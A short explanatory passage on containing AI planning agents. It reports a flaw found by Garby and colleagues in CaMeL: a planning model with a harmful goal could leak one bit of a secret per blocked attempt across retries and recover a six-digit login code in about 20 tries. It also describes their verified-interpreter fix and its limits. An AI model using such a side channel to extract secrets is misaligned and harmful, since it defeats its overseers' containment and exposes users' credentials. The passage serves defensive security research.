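A planning model with a harmful goal of its own would be much harder to contain. Garby and colleagues found a weakness in CaMeL that such a model could exploit, though a stranger normally couldn't because it requires writing the plan. When a plan fails, a program outside the protected interpreter starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and nothing tracks that bit from one attempt to the next. In principle, the model could learn a six-digit login code in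 about 20 attempts, since $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$.

They avoided this flaw in their own system by putting the whole loop inside an interpreter with machine-checked proofs. In their test, they simulated the bank and its tools inside the same language. A deployed agent also uses outside tools, servers and shared services, and a proof about the interpreter doesn't establish that those are secure.
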